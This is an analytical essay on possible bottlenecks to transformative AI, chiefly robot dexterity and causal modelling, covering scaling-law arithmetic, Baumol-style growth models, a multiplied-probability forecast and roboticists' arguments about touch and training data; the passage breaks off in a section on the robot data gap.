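# Technical bottlenecks to transformative AI: fine motor control, causal modelling and the limits of scaling current methods

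## Background: transformative AI, scaling, and what it means for a problem to resist scale

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that raises the long-run rate of economic growth well above its historical range. Whether and when it arrives may depend on a few tasks that machines still do badly. Such a task is a bottleneck if the overall result depends on it and it is hard to improve, because it then limits what progress on other tasks can achieve. Two often cited candidates are dexterity, the skilled handling of objects with fingers or grippers, and causal modelling, which means representing what causes what well enough to work out the effects of actions. Much of the progress in AI since about 2020 has come from scaling, which means adding computing power, data or model size while keeping the basic method the same. Researchers disagree about whether more scaling will remove these bottlenecks,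 and about whether AI can transform the economy while they remain.

### What counts as transformative

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that has since changed its name. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used it for AI that brings about a transition comparable to or bigger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, wrote that most people who encountered this definition took it to mean something much smaller, so he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than the changes around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

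A historical comparison conveys how large a change transformative AI would be but doesn't provide a test for it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) collected four definitions then in use and judged them all somewhat ambiguous. One, for instance, didn't specify what would count as a radical change to society, wealth or power. Economists have preferred to use growth rates. In The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (2023), Arjun Ramani, a journalist, and Zhengdong Wang, an AI researcher, give the baseline: trend growth in output per person in the world's leading economy has never passed 3% a year, even with electricity, computers and the internet. At 3%, output doubles in about 23 years. According to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson,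 Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets the threshold at productivity growth of at least three to five times the historical average. "Explosive growth" is stricter, at about 30% a year, which would double the world economy every two to three years. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* attributes that threshold to Davidson and to Erdil and Besiroglu, who have written on AI and growth. Because these thresholds differ so much, forecasters who agree about the technology may still disagree about whether it is transformative.

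*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) defines AI as transformative once capital (machines, buildings, computers) can replace labour closely enough to drive growth on its own. Capital cannot do this today, because extra machines soon add little without more or better workers. In the simplest case of full replacement, output is Y = AK + BL, where K is the stock of machines, L is the amount of labour, B is how much a unit of labour produces, and A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. The stock of machines then multiplies, and output grows with it, even without further inventions. Fine motor control matters directly in this model because building machines is largely physical work.

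Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) start from human abilities instead. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described it as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that the word "cognitive" seems to exclude physical tasks such as walking. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) excludes them deliberately. It defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it scores systems on ten kinds of mental ability, including reasoning and memory. GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, scored 57%. Motor skills and touch earn no points, so a system could score 100% without being able to tie a shoelace. The paper explicitly measures human-level AI and leaves "economy-level" AI to others.

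Karnofsky also allowed that AI could transform the world while lacking many abilities that people have. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models one way this could happen. In its most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and economic growth reaches 15% a year, with no rapid advance in robotics. The paper assigns no probability to this scenario. Its projections stop at 2030, largely because it leaves out robotics, so the scenario describes a burst of growth over a few years and not the long-run rate.

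One weakness of an economic definition is that we can apply it with confidence only after the fact. Another is that it doesn't specify any particular ability a system must have, but this also makes it the right definition here. If transformative AI meant matching every human skill, it would require dexterity by definition, and whether dexterity is needed would not be an open question.

### How current systems learn

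Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of recorded data. A language model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that came next more probable. DeepMind pretrained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*).

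Chinchilla shows that scaling involves a choice between adding parameters and adding training data. An earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The two took the same computing power to train, and Chinchilla did better on a large range of tests.

Robots have no comparable store of recordings to learn from, so their builders often make some. In imitation learning, a robot learns to copy demonstrations. For example, a person might use remote control (teleoperation) to fold a shirt with two robot arms several hundred times, while the system records the camera footage and the arms' movements. The model then learns to produce the movement that the person made in each situation. It is weakest in situations that no demonstration covered, and one small error can be enough to put the robot in one.

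Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, making actions that lead to reward more likely. For example, a simulated robot hand might try to turn a cube so that a given face points up, and earn a reward each time it succeeds. Nobody has to demonstrate the task, and the learner sees the consequences of its own actions, which matters for learning about cause and effect. The drawback is that learning takes many attempts. In 2023, Ramani and Wang thought developers could get the full benefit of either massive pretraining or interactive learning, but not yet both. Language model developers have since routinely combined the two by pretraining a model and then training it further with reinforcement learning. This is harder with a real robot because every attempt takes time and can break something.

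A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. If the instruction is to put the red cup in the sink, the model uses the current image to choose a small movement of the arm and gripper, then repeats this with a new image until the cup is in the sink. Developers commonly start with a model that has already learned something about what a red cup is from pictures and text on the internet, then train it to produce the movements using teleoperated demonstrations. Much of the debate about robots is over how far the plentiful internet data can make up for the scarcity of demonstrations.

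### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a system's error to the computing power, data or model size that went into it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) had already fitted such formulas to language models. The version that became standard comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text:

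L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. It is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next.

E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have, because text is not fully predictable. Many words can follow "she opened the", and no amount of learning will reveal which one the writer chose. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate E at 1.69, which corresponds to giving the right token a geometric mean probability of about 18%.

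The term A/N^a, where N is the number of parameters, is the extra loss due to the model's limited size. Even a perfectly trained model of finite size falls short of the ideal predictor, but the gap shrinks as N grows.

The term B/D^b is the penalty for limited data, where D is the number of training tokens. A and B are constants. The exponents a and b set how fast each penalty shrinks, and the 2022 fit gave a = 0.34 for size and b = 0.28 for data.

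Suppose a developer collects ten times as much data and changes nothing else. The data term falls to about 52% of its former value (10^−0.28 ≈ 0.52), and E does not change. For a model with Chinchilla's size and data, the published (rounded) values give a size term of about 0.08 and a data term of about 0.16, for a total loss near 1.94. Ten times the data lowers that loss to about 1.86. Cutting the data term to a tenth would take about 3,700 times the data.

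*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) revised those numbers by refitting the same formula. It got a data exponent of 0.366, and both that exponent and E differed from the original estimates by a statistically significant amount. With the new exponent, ten times the data leaves about 43% of the data term, and cutting the term to a tenth takes roughly 540 times the data instead of 3,700. The formula itself has lasted better. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) still fits the same five numbers, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), which studies how hard it is to pin down such estimates, describes the 2022 fitting method as widely used. A long extrapolation from any one fit therefore deserves some suspicion, since a modest change in the exponent changes the amount of data needed several-fold.

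### Three ways to resist scale

People who call a problem resistant to scale can mean quite different things by it, and the formula helps to separate them.

The strongest claim is that scaling brings no improvement at all. For example, a predictor of fair coin tosses is right half the time, even after seeing a million recorded tosses. In the formula, this means that either the exponent or the penalty is zero. Because the claim is so strong, one careful experiment in which error falls as data grows is enough to refute it.

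Alternatively, improvement may be real but too slow to be practical. Suppose a robot's failure rate falls as a power of the amount of training data, with an exponent of 0.28. The robot drops one object in ten, but a factory can tolerate only one in a thousand. Cutting failures a hundredfold would take about 14 million times as much data, so 1,000 hours of demonstrations would have to grow to 14 billion. Ten thousand people recording full-time would need about 700 years to collect that much. With an exponent of 0.366, they would need about 15 years. Whether such slow improvement is a barrier depends on the exponent and the cost of an hour of data, both of which can change.

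Finally, error may fall for a while and then level off at a floor set by something that isn't being scaled. For example, a robot that relies on cameras alone cannot measure how hard it is squeezing an egg, and its own fingers hide the point of contact. More video will reduce breakages only until the robot has learned what the images contain, but a touch sensor could lower the floor at once. The kind of data can also set a floor if the recordings lack information the task requires, which is often the worry about learning causes from passive observation. E in the formula is the floor for a predictor that sees only the preceding text, and a predictor with more information could have a lower one. Holding any input fixed raises the floor. By the 2022 estimates, a model of Chinchilla's size would level off at a loss of about 1.77 even with unlimited data, compared with an E of 1.69.

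A curve that falls slowly can look much the same as one close to its floor over a narrow range of dataset sizes, and robot experiments seldom cover a wide one. Slow improvement is a reason to seek cheaper data or a more efficient method, but once a system has reached its floor, money spent on more of the same data is wasted.

### Moravec's paradox

Researchers suspected that physical skill was a special case long before scaling laws. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that giving them a one-year-old's powers of perception and movement was difficult or impossible. This observation is called Moravec's paradox. In 1994 the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the main lesson of thirty-five years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems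 are hard".

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Natural selection has refined perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, and people do both so well that they don't notice the difficulty. Abstract reasoning is recent, and he thought it seems hard only because humans are still bad at it. If he is right, older skills should be harder to engineer.

Moravec's paradox describes the past few decades fairly well but is less reliable as a law. Face recognition, for example, is an ancient skill that machines now perform very well. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks the paradox reflects which problems AI researchers find worth working on and cannot predict which ones will turn out to be hard. Even if Moravec was right about the cause, his argument is about how hard a skill is to build, and it doesn't establish which kind of resistance to scale to expect. A skill that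 took evolution a very long time to produce might need only more data of the right sort.

### The main positions

The views in this dispute overlap, and several of them are compatible with one another.

- Some economists and AI researchers, Ramani and Wang among them, hold that the hardest essential tasks limit the whole, so that growth cannot greatly accelerate without progress in manipulating the physical world.
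- Ben Jones, an economist whose work Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, summarise, argues that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would constrain innovation even if machine intelligence were unlimited.
- Sceptics about robot learning hold that dexterity depends on touch and on the body in ways that more recorded demonstrations will not capture.
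- Some researchers on causality hold that a system trained only to predict recordings does not learn what would happen if someone stepped in and changed things.
- Critics of deep learning hold that its current methods are close to their limits and that further progress needs new ideas.
- Optimists about scale hold that robots are simply behind language models on the same road, and that more data and ordinary engineering will close the gap.
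- Others hold that the order of events is the reverse of what the sceptics assume: AI could first automate cognitive work, including AI research, and then help to solve whatever is left.

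## The argument that the hardest tasks limit the whole

In their 2023 essay in The Gradient, Ramani and Wang argue that the hardest problems in AI will limit how much it speeds up growth. If AI improves most of the economy but the rest is essential and stays slow, the slow part limits overall growth. They expect AI to have an effect on the scale of the steam engine or the internet, without greatly accelerating growth.

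Ramani and Wang's main technical example is fine motor control. Tying shoelaces was still an open problem for robots in 2023, and housing, health care, manufacturing and transport all involve a lot of physical handling. They also point to causal models. A system that imitates recorded decisions can wrongly treat its own past actions as evidence about the world. For instance, after prescribing a drug, it might infer that the patient must have the disease the drug treats. Another example is embodiment. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan holds that thinking exists to serve a body and can't be separated from having one.

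These examples aren't equally important to an argument about growth. Construction requires handling materials, so clumsy robots limit output directly. A causal model is valuable only for what it helps a system do, so the lack of one holds back the economy only if systems without it fail at some essential job. Ramani and Wang concede that we may not need to solve some, or even all, of these problems.

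They add that society may keep AI out of the sectors that most need it. London pays its Underground drivers close to twice the national median, although the technology to at least partly replace them has existed for decades. Some of the essay's claims about the state of AI were soon out of date, but its economic argument is much older than the AI it describes.

### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol described the mechanism in the 1960s. He and William Bowen used the example of a Schubert string quartet, which still takes four players as long to perform as it ever did. Factory workers, meanwhile, produce far more per hour than they used to, and their pay has risen. Musicians' pay has to rise too, or they would leave for other work, so concerts become more expensive relative to factory goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

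Slow-improving sectors also limit the growth of whole economies. Farming and manufacturing became vastly more productive, and their share of spending fell because food and televisions became cheap. Health care and education still need a lot of labour, and they take up a growing share of income. As the fast sectors improve, overall growth depends more on the slow ones. Uneven innovation has a similar effect within a single product, since better engine software does little for a car whose battery hasn't improved. Ramani and Wang cite work by Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, who found in US data that uneven innovation has slowed total productivity growth.

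Ramani and Wang illustrate the point with an economy that does only two things, writing think-pieces and constructing buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster but construction no faster, they suggest, the economy might only double in size. They add in a footnote that the exact number depends on how demand responds to prices and incomes, and it can vary enormously.

### How much depends on the elasticity

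Economists often model such cases with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. With two equally weighted inputs, it is

Y = (½·W^r + ½·C^r)^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s

Here Y is total output, W is the amount of writing, C is the amount of construction, and s is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily writing and construction can replace each other. If s is 0.5 and construction becomes 1% more expensive relative to writing, buyers reduce the ratio of construction to writing by only 0.5%.

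Let W and C both start at 1, so that Y is 1, and then raise W to 100.

- With s = 0.5, r is −1, and Y = 1/(½·0.01 + ½·1) = 1.98.
- With s = 1, the formula becomes the square root of W times C, and Y = 10.
- With s = 2, r is ½, and Y = (½·10 + ½·1)² = 30.25.

The same hundredfold gain therefore doubles the economy or multiplies it by thirty, depending on the elasticity. Ramani and Wang's figure corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.5. At that value, even an unlimited amount of writing could not more than double output, whereas at 1 or above output has no upper limit.

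This calculation holds the amount of construction fixed, which is too pessimistic if writers can retrain as builders. Suppose that half the workforce starts in each sector and people can move freely. With an elasticity of 0.5, output after the hundredfold gain is highest when 91% of workers are in construction. It is then 3.3 times its original level, and it could not exceed 4 times that level however productive writing became. Nearly everyone ends up in the sector that didn't improve, which is Baumol's disease, but the economy still grows a good deal more than it would with construction fixed.

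The size of the sector that AI cannot improve matters as much as the elasticity. If AI can improve 90% of the economy (by its initial share of spending) instead of half, the ceiling on output at an elasticity of 0.5 rises from 2 to 10 times its initial level, even if no worker moves between sectors. A tenfold rise over thirty years is growth of about 8% a year. The world's leading economies have never sustained growth near that pace, although this growth would stop once the economy neared the ceiling.

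Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between the tasks that make up production. At that value, the hundredfold gain in the two-sector example would raise output by only 35%. They cite a review of many studies that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3, and newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.7. They argue that the figure for tasks should be lower, because the capital-labour figure also includes firms' freedom to hand a task from workers to machines. They also argue that if computing could easily replace other inputs, its share of income should have risen as it got cheaper. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% at the end of the 1990s to 3.0%.

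That is fairly good evidence for an elasticity below one. But it comes from an economy in which machines could do little mental work, and it doesn't show how many tasks AI can take over. Jones and Tonetti treat machines and workers as perfect substitutes within a single task, so a low elasticity between tasks is a serious constraint only while some tasks still need people.

### When the product is new ideas

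In most growth models, faster long-run growth comes from new ideas. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones therefore apply the same kind of production function to research. Ramani and Wang give the example of a scientist who summarises papers and pipettes fluids into test tubes. If AI takes over the summaries, the pipetting still determines when the next paper appears.

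Suppose AI automates some research tasks and then no more. Aghion and colleagues find that with an elasticity below one, research becomes more productive but long-run growth returns to its old rate. With an elasticity of exactly one, growth is permanently faster. Above one, machines can fully replace researchers, and accumulating more machines makes growth explode without further automation. This is one reason the three economists regard an elasticity below one as the natural assumption.

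Ramani and Wang quote the economist Matt Clancy, who wrote that if we can't automate everything, "we get no acceleration at all". This is right if automation happens once and stops, but too strong if it continues. Aghion and colleagues also consider a case in which AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks every year. Researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and growth settles at a higher rate even though some tasks always remain. At least in this model, growth can therefore speed up if progress on dexterity is slow, but not if there is no progress at all.

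If AI automates every research task, growth can explode, provided new ideas don't become too hard to find. Even then, Aghion and colleagues suggest that physical limits might prevent it. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved only modestly and face a thermodynamic limit on their efficiency. Even with an AI of unlimited intelligence, output could remain finite if some essential process resisted improvement. Whether automated research could get around such limits is a separate dispute.

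In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, economic growth depends heavily on the speed of automation. If AI continues the pattern of US business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy progress as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060, which in practice means that the model has broken down and growth is extremely fast. Both simulations include what Jones and Tonetti call weak links, tasks that hold back the rest. They warn that the draft's numbers may change, and I would not rely on either date.

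Their historical analysis is more solid. They calculate that 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950. Most of the gain came from giving new tasks to machines that kept improving, and relatively little came from better machines for tasks that were already automated. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will accelerate only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links.

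Critics mostly accept that the hardest tasks limit growth but dispute how much. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, notes that Jones's fastest scenario has growth of 13% by 2040, but expects at least 30%, predicting that automation will come sooner. Either figure would be transformative. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to how seriously each group takes weak links. In an earlier post, Coey (2025) argued that cost disease is mostly a distraction, since AI could transform broad sectors and greatly raise living standards while total growth stagnated. That is a fair warning against assuming that little will change without a growth explosion, but it doesn't address whether growth will accelerate.

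### Ten steps to 0.4%

Ramani and Wang say that the obstacles are stronger in combination than individually. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) quantify a similar idea in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They wrote it for an Open Philanthropy essay contest, which defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. They took "human cost" to mean $25 an hour, including any robot body. They listed ten things that must go right and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded. To test the method, they repeated the exercise for 2100.

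| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable algorithms exist | 60% | 85% |
| AI can learn tasks faster than people do | 40% | not needed |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 90% |
| Chip and power production grow enough | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 95% |
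| War does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 95% |
| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 98% |
| All of them together | 0.4% | 41% |

The robot estimate rests on a rough calculation. If a robot body lasts 20,000 working hours and $10 of the $25 an hour goes on the body, it can cost up to $200,000. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders guessed that Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot, would sell for about that much, though with very limited hands, while Tesla was talking of $20,000 for its own humanoid. They were more worried about production volume, because they estimated that for AI to do a tenth of the world's work, robots might have to supply 800 billion hours a year, which would mean building 40 million robots a year. By comparison, Tesla took 13 years to get from its first car to a million cars a year.

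Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubt the cost and quantity of robots more than their skill, and robots are far from the least likely step in their forecast. Raising the robot factor to 100% lifts their overall probability only from 0.4% to 0.7%. The least likely step is lowering running costs enough. They estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second and that the hardware of 2023 was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain. They expected hardware to improve at most a hundredfold in 15 years, so software would have to make up the rest.

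### Does the method mislead?

The arithmetic is correct, but multiplying many probabilities can mislead, for example when the steps are correlated. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each of five technical steps has an independent 90% chance of success if it is fast and 30% if it is slow. Each step then has a 60% chance overall, and multiplying five of those gives about 8%. But the chance that all five succeed is about 30%, because they tend to succeed together.

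Conditional probabilities solve this problem if the forecaster actually conditions each step on the success of the earlier ones. In the example, the probabilities would rise from 60% to 75%, 84%, 88% and 89%, because each success makes a fast future more likely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that their probabilities are conditional, and that their forecast for chip production would otherwise be far below 46%. But their first five probabilities don't clearly rise. This is what we would expect if they had conditioned too little, though it doesn't prove a mistake, because the steps differ in difficulty.

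*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* gives a 30% chance of derailment by war. A commenter on the paper's Effective Altruism Forum page objected that this figure makes sense while chip production is concentrated in Taiwan, but the paper's earlier steps assume that production has expanded massively. The authors called this a great criticism and said they might have anchored too much on today's distribution of factories. The chances of the steps also depend on when the others succeed. If the algorithms arrive early, there is more time to train systems and build factories, and less time for a war to break out first.

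A second danger is leaving out other routes to the goal. A critic in another thread on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* compared the method to estimating a 1 in 32 chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above average, because each of the five must be above its own average. The right answer is 1 in 2, since a high value can make up for a low one. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that conditional probabilities deal with this, but these account for correlation between steps, not for routes that the list of steps excludes. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders have a better defence on running costs, where, as the critic acknowledged, they let efficient software compensate for weak hardware.

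The list also includes shocks that slow AI down but none that speed it up. The critic who raised the point about Taiwan proposed adding three favourable shocks, such as the opposite of a depression, each with a 5% chance of putting the world on track. This would raise the total from 0.4% to 14.2%. Those 5% guesses are probably generous, because a world that is decades behind would need an enormous push to catch up. Even at 1% each, the total is about 3%, several times the original.

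Finally, multiplying ten moderate probabilities nearly always gives a small product. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten have a geometric mean of about 58%. Raising each to 75%, which is not a bold claim about any single step, gives 5.6%, fourteen times the original result. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy. His best-known example is Nate Silver's 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which came from six hurdles at 50% each. One commenter thought two examples were too few to establish a fallacy, and noted that businesses successfully estimate sales by multiplying the share of customers who pass each stage. But businesses can measure those shares, and nobody has data on how often civilisations scale up robot production.

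The best defence of the framework in "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" is that it gives 41% for 2100, so it doesn't force a tiny number. The paper's pessimism is about the deadline. It also invites readers to substitute their own estimates. The exercise is useful for identifying which step someone doubts, but the 0.4% figure is too sensitive to small changes to rely on heavily.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's chain also sets a stricter test than whether AI will transform growth, since an AI that did half of all human work cheaply would fail it. They think AI without robots would have a fairly limited effect, because about 90% of workers earn less than $25 an hour and few of the rest do purely electronic work. That argument weakens quickly if AI costs much less than $25 an hour. A world with brilliant, cheap software and poor robots scores zero in their chain, but in the production function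 it still gets richer, by an amount that depends on the elasticity and on how much of the economy still needs physical labour.

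## The case that dexterity will not come from more data alone

How much physical labour people will still have to do depends largely on how capable robot hands become. Several humanoid robot companies hope to repeat the success of language models by training one large model on a huge number of examples of people using their hands. Two senior roboticists have made the best-known arguments against this plan. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks these companies are collecting the wrong kind of data. Ken Goldberg, of the University of California, Berkeley, thinks they have far too little data.

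In scaling-law terms, Brooks predicts an error floor that more video won't lower, while Goldberg predicts that more data will reduce error, but slowly and expensively. Both have a commercial interest in the question, since each co-founded a company that sells simpler warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors' money.

### What speech, vision and language had in common

Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), criticised companies' plans to train humanoid robots on video of people. Figure, a humanoid company, had announced that it would teach its robots new skills from first-person video, and Tesla had reportedly begun to record workers doing chores while wearing helmets and backpacks with five cameras. The precedent for these plans is end-to-end learning, in which a single model learns the whole path from input to output without hand-written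 rules. Brooks accepts that this approach transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language, but argues that engineers had prepared the input very carefully in all three cases.

Engineers process a microphone's signal before a typical speech recogniser learns from it. They sample the sound perhaps 16,000 times a second, boost the high frequencies that distinguish consonants, cut the result into frames about 25 milliseconds long and split each frame into frequency bands. Much of this came from telephone engineers, who had to find out how far they could compress a voice before listeners stopped understanding it. For images, engineers arrange the pixels in a grid, so that neighbouring points stay neighbours, and use a convolutional network, which detects the same patterns everywhere in the picture. Kunihiko Fukushima modelled an early version on cells in the visual cortex of cats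 and monkeys. For language, a program breaks text into tokens, and the model turns each token into a long list of numbers (12,288 in GPT-3).

Brooks traces these front ends to older inventions for recording sound, pictures and words so that people elsewhere could understand them later. But there is no established way to capture what a fingertip feels, store it and replay it to another person, so Brooks thinks engineers don't yet know what a learning system would need to receive.

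This is a shaky argument for hand-built structure. By Brooks's own account, language models learn both their tokens and the numbers that represent them from data. Since about 2020, image models with much less built-in structure than convolutional networks have matched them when given enough training data. The point about recording is stronger. People can understand speech over the telephone, so we know the signal contains enough information for that, but no recording of touch has passed a similar test.

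### What touch does for the hand

The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 low-threshold mechanoreceptors, nerve endings that respond to light contact. Brooks takes this number from a review of work by the neuroscientist Roland Johansson, and *Hierarchical Human-Inspired Control Strategies for Prosthetic Hands* gives the same one. About 1,000 of these receptors are at the tip of each finger. Estimates cited in *Data-driven design guide for vibrotactile display layouts by continuous mapping* put the density of touch fibres at up to 241 per square centimetre in the fingertips and about 58 in the palm.

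These receptors come in four types. Merkel endings respond to gentle indentation and help people feel shape and texture. Meissner endings detect the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip, so the hand can tighten its grip in time. Pacinian endings detect fast vibration, and Ruffini endings detect stretching of the skin. Sensors in the muscles and tendons add information about the force the whole arm exerts. Cameras do not directly record any of this information.

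Brooks's most vivid evidence is a pair of videos from Johansson's laboratory. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, she tries again with anaesthetised fingertips, although she can still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles. She repeatedly fails to pick up a match, gives up on one that has fallen on the table, and fumbles to turn the next one the right way round. She eventually lights it, but takes four times as long.

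One person's performance just after losing a sense is limited evidence, since she had spent her life relying on it. A reader of Brooks's essay objected that an algorithm could learn the same task from different inputs. People do adapt somewhat to losing touch. In *Acute Loss of Tactile Input Leads to General Compensatory Changes*, volunteers moved eight pegs between a tray and a board. Numbing their fingers changed their timing and the forces they used, and they compensated by coordinating their eyes and hands differently. But in *Loss of haptic feedback impairs control of hand posture*, Miall, Rosenthal and colleagues (2019) studied three people with permanent sensory loss throughout the arm, who all still reported difficulty with everyday manual tasks. Even long practice at relying on vision evidently doesn't replace touch completely, at least in humans.

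### Can cameras replace touch?

The telephone test also applies to video. If a person can do a task through a robot while seeing only its camera images, those images must contain enough information for the task. Goldberg makes essentially this argument in The Investor's Podcast's *The Real Robotics Timeline w/ Ken Goldberg* (2025). For many years surgical robots gave surgeons no sense of touch, yet surgeons used them to sew wounds and remove gallbladders, judging force by watching the tissue deform. He offers this only as a hypothesis, and adds that getting a machine to interpret such images is extremely difficult. Still, the two leading sceptics disagree about whether robots need touch.

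Surgery suits cameras because they give the surgeon a close view of the instrument tips. Brooks's counterexample is reaching into the inside pocket of a bag, recognising several objects by feel and pulling out the right one. A camera on the robot's head can't help with that, however much video the robot has learned from. Whether vision guarantees a minimum level of performance therefore depends on the task and on where the cameras are. Figure has reportedly put a camera in the palm of its robot's hand.

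Brooks's claim is also narrower than his title suggests. When a reader proposed infrared, ultrasonic and other sensors, he replied that he was arguing only against relying solely on ordinary cameras. Companies could answer that objection by recording more than video. Current teleoperation is often inadequate too, though, because a robot that copies demonstrations also copies their limitations. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who points out that operators get no force feedback from the robot's wrists and can do little with its fingers except open and close them.

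Brooks describes a more promising approach, a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about 10 centimetres away, and the robot's fingers follow the wearer's. Sensors on the robot hand record touch, and the wearer feels some of the force at the joints. Brooks considers this an improvement on video but thinks it still captures far less than a human hand senses.

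### Following a plan

Brooks also thinks robots are learning the wrong thing. Most learn a policy, which maps current sensor readings to the robot's immediate action. He suggests that people often follow a plan made of subtasks and use touch to adjust how they carry it out. For example, someone lighting a match plans to grip it, turn it and strike it, and if it slips slightly, they adjust their grip but keep the same plan. If so, a robot would need to learn both how to form such plans and how to modify them in response to touch.

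This half of his case is less developed. He bases it on personal experience and some of the research on touch, and doesn't show that a policy can't behave the same way. A policy with a memory of recent events could follow a plan without storing it as an explicit list of steps. Many vision-language-action models already predict a short stretch of movement at a time, which goes at least slightly beyond reacting moment by moment.

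### Brooks's forecast

In September 2025 Brooks predicted that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* contrasts this with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had called it "a few-years-away problem" that March. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, added that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He allowed that dexterity might improve markedly and still be pathetic, which makes the prediction hard to score. He was confident, at least for the next ten years, that robots are being trained on the wrong data and to learn the wrong thing, but conceded that his doubts about learning as an approach might not hold up.

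In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks records that by July 2026 he hadn't changed his older forecast: dexterous hands would become generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hoped, by 2040. His reasoning is mostly historical. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), he argues that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to produce solid laboratory demonstrations, and that hardware then takes decades to spread. He first saw a talk about a self-driving car on a German motorway in 1987, and driverless taxis are still a tiny share of the cars in San Francisco. History is a sensible starting point, but this argument assumes that research continues at roughly its past speed, which AI might change.

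Brooks's forecast is also about humanoids, and it is worse news for their makers than for economic growth because much of the economy could automate the handling of objects with other machines. He reports that suction grippers have improved greatly since 2018 and now pick items from jumbled piles much better than any jointed hand. He also expects large markets for specialised grippers that handle fruit, clothing or small mechanical parts.

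### The 100,000-year data gap

*Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (Goldberg, 2025) compares the data available for language with the data available for robots. A person would need about 100,000 years to take in the text and images used to train a large model. In a podcast, Goldberg explains the calculation for text, which uses a reading speed of 238 words a minute. At that speed, a person reading without a break would cover about 12.5 trillion words in 100,000 years.

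Robot training data must combine video with the commands that moved the robot's motors, and the internet contains almost none of it. The largest such dataset reported by August 2025 held about one year of recordings. Many people and robots had collected it in less than a year, so Goldberg calculates that matching the data used to train language models would take another 100,000 years at that rate. Teleoperation is slow because eight hours of work produce only eight hours of data, he told The Robot Report (*Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots*, 2025).

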